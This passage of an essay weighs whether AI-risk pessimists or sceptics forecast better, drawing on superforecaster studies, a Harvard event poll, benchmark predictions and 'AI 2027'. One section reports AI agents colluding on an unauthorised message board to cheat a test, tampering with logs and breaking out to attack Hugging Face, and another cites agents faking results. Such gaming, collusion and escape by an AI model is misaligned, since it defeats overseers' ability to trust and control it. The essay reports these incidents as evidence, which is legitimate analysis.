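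The review compared superforecasters with Carlsmith rather than with their own earlier opinions, so we know what they believed after studying the arguments but not how much their views had changed. Carlsmith changed his own view only slightly. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers, and thought the sixth step was largely a matter of ethics. But he accepted that he had to lower his confidence somewhat, because he would have raised it if the superforecasters had given higher numbers.

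### An interview or an evening

Working AI researchers are also useful to study, because they know the technology but mostly chose it for reasons other than safety. In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them, mostly authors at leading machine-learning conferences, and took them through the main arguments about advanced AI. Some months later, roughly half of those who answered a follow-up said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These results are more encouraging for the arguments than the superforecasters' change of two hundredths of a point, but they are much weaker evidence. A researcher who became only slightly more curious could truthfully report a lasting effect, and some may have reported one out of politeness to the interviewer.

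The public event with the largest reported effect took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counter-arguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous polls taken before and after the event.

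About 180 people came. The first poll got 129 answers and the second got 113, and the two men could match 89 people across both. The 40 who answered only the first poll would include anyone who answered it and then left, unimpressed, before the second.

Audience members estimated the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and those figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, so a few people whose answers are near the middle can shift the median by 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

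Newcomers changed their answers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine raised their answers and none lowered them, and the group's mean rose by 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised their answers and the mean rose by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answers and two lowered them, which is few enough that the fall could easily be chance. But the pattern across the whole audience is fairly clear, and it is what one would expect if people who already knew the arguments had little left to learn from hearing them again.

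Before the talk, newcomers and experts gave similar estimates. People who had heard little about the case for AI catastrophe already put its probability at around 50%, ten times the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. They presumably came to a lecture with that title because they were worried, and their worry can't have come mainly from the lecture's arguments. So the audience was self-selected for worry about AI, even if few of its members had chosen AI safety as a career.

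There was no comparison group, such as people attending a talk by a sceptic that evening. Everyone answered the second poll minutes after listening to Soares, when agreement was easiest, and nobody polled them again later. Soares also co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the possible social pressure, and the polls' anonymity helps reduce that pressure. The event is decent evidence that an articulate advocate can make interested newcomers more worried for an evening, but advocates of many false claims could probably do the same.

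### Weak arguments or resistant sceptics

An hour of conversation moved a Harvard audience by 6 points, while 80 hours of study barely moved superforecasters. Part of this difference comes from measuring the changes in percentage points, because in odds the two groups responded to a similar degree. Someone at 50% can rise to 56% on fairly weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. The same ratio would take a sceptic from 0.10% to 0.13%, which is slightly more than the median sceptic in the institute's project moved.

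Given that comparison, the sceptics look less stubborn, but the arguments also look less powerful. If the case for AI catastrophe contained a proof that most people had never seen, we would expect a careful reader's odds to rise by a factor of ten or a hundred. The typical participant's odds did not rise by anything close to that in either study.

A believer in AI risk can reply that the sceptics were the wrong people to ask. The institute picked the sceptics in its second project for their low estimates. It didn't pick the superforecasters in the tournament that way, but they had earned their title by predicting events a few months ahead, and on such questions it is usually accurate to assume that little will change. Someone easily moved by long arguments for upheaval would have scored badly and never become a superforecaster. If that is right, their resistance to the arguments partly reflects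 how they were selected and is weaker evidence about AI.

How much the superforecasters' scepticism should lower a reader's confidence in the case for serious AI risk depends on how likely she thinks they were to stay unconvinced by a sound case and by an unsound one. Suppose she gives the case a 50% chance of being sound, and expects superforecasters who studied it to stay unconvinced 90% of the time if it is unsound and 40% of the time if it is sound. Their scepticism then lowers her 50% to about 31%. If she thinks they are so resistant that they would stay unconvinced by a sound case 85% of the time, it lowers her 50% only to about 49%. Resistance can make their verdict nearly worthless as evidence, but it can't make the verdict count in favour of the case.

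The sceptics' habit also has some merit. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the failure of this one to persuade a group of smart people with good forecasting records strongly suggests that it is wrong too. Another reader objected that those records come from geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and that several members of the concerned group had records as good or better. Some skilled forecasters also give higher estimates. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, although they may have taken up the question because it worried them, and a takeover would not necessarily kill anyone.

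The concerned participants deserve the same suspicion. The people who nominated them knew their views, their estimates were far above those of the tournament's AI experts, and the median concerned participant spent less than half as long on the project as the median sceptic. That they didn't lower their estimates to 1% is about as informative as the sceptics not raising theirs to that level. Karger and colleagues suspect that forecasters on long-range questions look for evidence that confirms what they already think, because the outcome won't be known in time to prove them wrong. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

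In the second project, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think people were mostly making a sensible inference, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably seen something surprising. But it also means a participant could follow every argument from the other side, have no answer to some of them, and still wait for her friends to change their minds first.

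## Forecasting records: whether the worried have been more accurate

Once an AI forecast's date has passed, anyone can compare the forecast with what happened, whatever drew the forecaster to the subject. Similarly, a meteorologist may have chosen her career because storms terrify her, but if it rains on 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, her fear hasn't biased her forecasts.

The two groups' forecasts can be compared using likelihood ratios. Suppose one group gave an event a 40% chance and the other gave it 10%. If the event happens, it favours the first group's view of the world by 4 to 1. If it doesn't happen, that favours the second group's view, but only by 1.5 to 1 (90% against 60%). If both groups gave the event a 40% chance, the result favours neither, however dramatic it is.

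Skill at predicting next year's AI may not extend to the end of the century, though. *Is It So Much to Ask* (Dickens, 2025) cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on long-range forecasters, so nobody knows whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. Climate modellers could also test their theories on global temperature, the quantity they were worried about, whereas AI forecasters can mostly test theirs on exam scores and company revenues. Someone could predict those perfectly for ten years and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of AI.

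### The tournament's first results

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

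The two groups did differ on AI. The institute compared their probability forecasts with AI systems' later results on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio favouring experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
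| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results are far from independent, since a single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, could explain all of them. Counted as one typical result, they favour the experts by about 2.8 to 1. If they were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1.

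Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on the questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. Like the AI experts, these climate specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did. Specialists may generally expect their own field to move quickly. If so, AI experts would have looked perceptive in any period when AI happened to move quickly.

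The institute also checked whether more accurate forecasters had been more or less worried about the long term. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so this record doesn't show that the better forecasters sided with either the pessimists or the sceptics. But the resolved questions ranged from bioweapons to carbon capture, and people who foresaw AI progress in particular could still have been more worried about AI.

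Some questions that resolve in 2030 could provide more evidence. For example, experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups expected that outcome.

### Progress that keeps beating forecasts

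Forecasters also underestimated AI progress outside the tournament. Between 2021 and 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that professional superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin, while Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

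Experts have made the same mistake more recently. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel predicted the best score any AI would reach on a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, so each problem was worth nearly seven points. The size of the miss is therefore uncertain, but it is in the same direction as the misses in the earlier contests.

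These errors affect risk estimates through the speed of progress. In the panel's 2026 round, described earlier, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the overall risk at 3.6%. If she raises that 20% to 50% after a run of surprises, her estimate becomes 6%. That increase is far too small to take a superforecaster from 0.38% to the safety researchers' 25%. The record also doesn't show whether people would stop a dangerous system in time, which is where the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report disagreed with him most. They gave advanced AI by 2070 a higher probability than he did.

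The panel's experts work in many fields, so their errors don't show how well worried people forecast. A better sample is the 421 people who predicted 2025 AI progress in an AI Digest survey. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as mostly junior, with views common in the AI safety community.

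The forecasters' median predictions for benchmarks were good. They predicted a top score of 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their predictions were too high for a software test (88% predicted, 80.9% actual) and too low for a cybersecurity test (62% predicted, 82% actual). They did worse at predicting AI's effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenues of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

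Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made similar errors. When she scored her forecasts in a post on Planned Obsolescence, she found they had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. If worried people exaggerated everything about AI, they would have overestimated revenue too.

In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison provides little evidence about whether pessimists are more accurate, because it groups people by when they expect such AI, not by how dangerous they think it will be.

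### Grading "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-writers published a more ambitious set of predictions in April 2025. Their scenario, "AI 2027", describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the co-writers, says they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. A detailed scenario will always be wrong somewhere, so it should be judged by how far events have departed from it.

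The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, so at that rate a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. For example, the best score on a software benchmark was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The team judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on schedule, including that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use.

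The 65% depends on how one combines the measures. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which the team thought gave that subject too much weight. Later in 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the pace at roughly 70–90% and used 75% as a working figure. The team had meanwhile dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the higher figure doesn't establish that reality was catching up with the scenario. The team also reported clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and the team's largest error was again to overestimate how much the public would care about AI.

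The team graded its own work but published the individual results so that others could check them. Those results suggest that worried forecasters predicted progress about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as it was. Someone who had expected a third of the scenario's pace would have predicted about half the actual pace. An outsider can therefore fault Kokotajlo's timing and still prefer his forecast to that of a sceptic who expected AI to stall.

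Kokotajlo earned his reputation with a 2021 blog post predicting the following five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right. American limits on chip exports to China and an AI victory over humans at the game Diplomacy both came earlier than he had predicted, and the rise he expected in AI-generated propaganda did not happen. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped write "AI 2027". Selection affects this record too, because if a hundred people had written such posts in 2021, we would hear today about the one who did best. "AI 2027" is a fairer test of Kokotajlo because people were already watching him when he published it.

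Sceptics have published fewer detailed scenarios, but some have made dated predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a reply to the scenario, predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. These predictions would be easier to score if they included probabilities and a definition of "scary" that both sides accepted.

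### The attack on Hugging Face

The case for worry depends partly on AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, and forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue are a poor guide to who understands that. "AI 2027" predicted that by late 2025 a leading model would flatter its users and, in a few contrived demonstrations, hide evidence of failure to get better ratings. It also predicted that real use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The AI Futures Project conceded a possible counterexample in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", although users had partly prompted it. If that counts, the worried forecasters underestimated misbehaviour.

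The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test, was much more serious. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, says about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. Within four hours they had a method that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, partly by tampering with logs, and the attack grew out of this effort. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and called it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

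This favours the pessimists only if they thought it more likely beforehand than sceptics did. If safety researchers would have given such an attack a 30% chance by the end of 2026 and sceptics 10%, it favours the researchers by 3 to 1. If both would have said 30%, it favours neither side, and a sceptic can consistently say that she always expected badly supervised software agents to do damage. Asking people now what they would have said in June can't replace a dated forecast, because they already know the attack happened.

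Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, called it a major warning shot and listed things about it that had surprised her. Her surprise suggests that even some worried experts had given its details a low probability. The attack is still evidence, since an event to which one side gave 5% and the other 1% favours the first side by 5 to 1.

The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of a much worse event from both experts and superforecasters in its 2026 survey on major AI harms, which closed on 10 June, a month before the attack. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance to an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage, and experts gave it 62%. If an attack next year met that threshold, the result would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1, although superforecasters in the tournament were much less worried about extinction.

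A question on which the camps disagree would be more useful. The eight-week project's question about an AI that can copy itself and avoid being shut down is a better candidate, because sceptics put the probability at only about 1%. But an escape from a test environment would meet only part of that question's criteria.

Questions about more ordinary misbehaviour would resolve sooner. METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Safety researchers and sceptics could predict how many more incidents METR will record next year, and how many will involve agents working together. They would have to agree on how to count, because a rise could come from closer monitoring or from more people using agents.

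### Whether anyone can forecast extinction

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, think no forecasting record could justify an estimate of extinction risk. They first made the argument in 2024 and republished it more than two years later because talk of p(doom) was influencing policy more than ever.

They recognise three ways to support a probability. The first is to look at similar past events, as an insurer does with drivers' accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate it from a theory, as an astronomer uses physics to work out the risk from an asteroid, but nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence. The third is personal judgment, which other people can trust only if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions. If an excellent election forecaster announced without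 evidence that aliens would land within a year, her record on elections would be no reason to believe her.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules barely penalize forecasters who exaggerate small risks. If two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never goes below 1%, she will give a one-in-a-million danger a probability ten thousand times too high. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. This assumes that the two forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, as people do in a tournament, about 100,000 would be enough, but no tournament is anywhere near that size.

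This is a strong reason not to trust anyone's choice between 0.01% and 1%, but a weaker reason not to trust a choice between 1% and 25%. If someone gave a 25% chance to each of 20 independent disasters and none of them happened, her estimates would look badly wrong, because there would be only a 0.3% chance of that result if they were right. High estimates of AI risk are hard to check this way because there aren't 20 comparable disasters to score.

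If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, correcting safety researchers' estimates for self-selection won't make them reliable, because the researchers may have no forecasting skill to begin with. The superforecasters' 0.38% has the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless say that anyone who insists on using such estimates should prefer the superforecasters', since past research found that subject experts forecast worse than trained forecasters. The tournament's results don't support this preference. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the experts did better on AI.

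They object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of numbers that don't come from a validated method. They don't reject forecasting altogether. They approve of predicting AI milestones, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel. AI as Normal Technology also says in its new preface that forecasters don't intend to mislead.

The usual reply is that governments have to judge the risk anyway. A safety rule that costs $10 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth pays for itself if that chance was above 1% to begin with. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if nobody has written down an estimate.

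Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments should choose policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible ones. This works for cheap measures with other benefits, such as better computer security. But governments can't use it to decide whether to restrict AI development, because the downsides are large and the benefits depend on the size of the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such restrictions partly because they think these would probably increase existential risk, but no validated method supports that judgment either.
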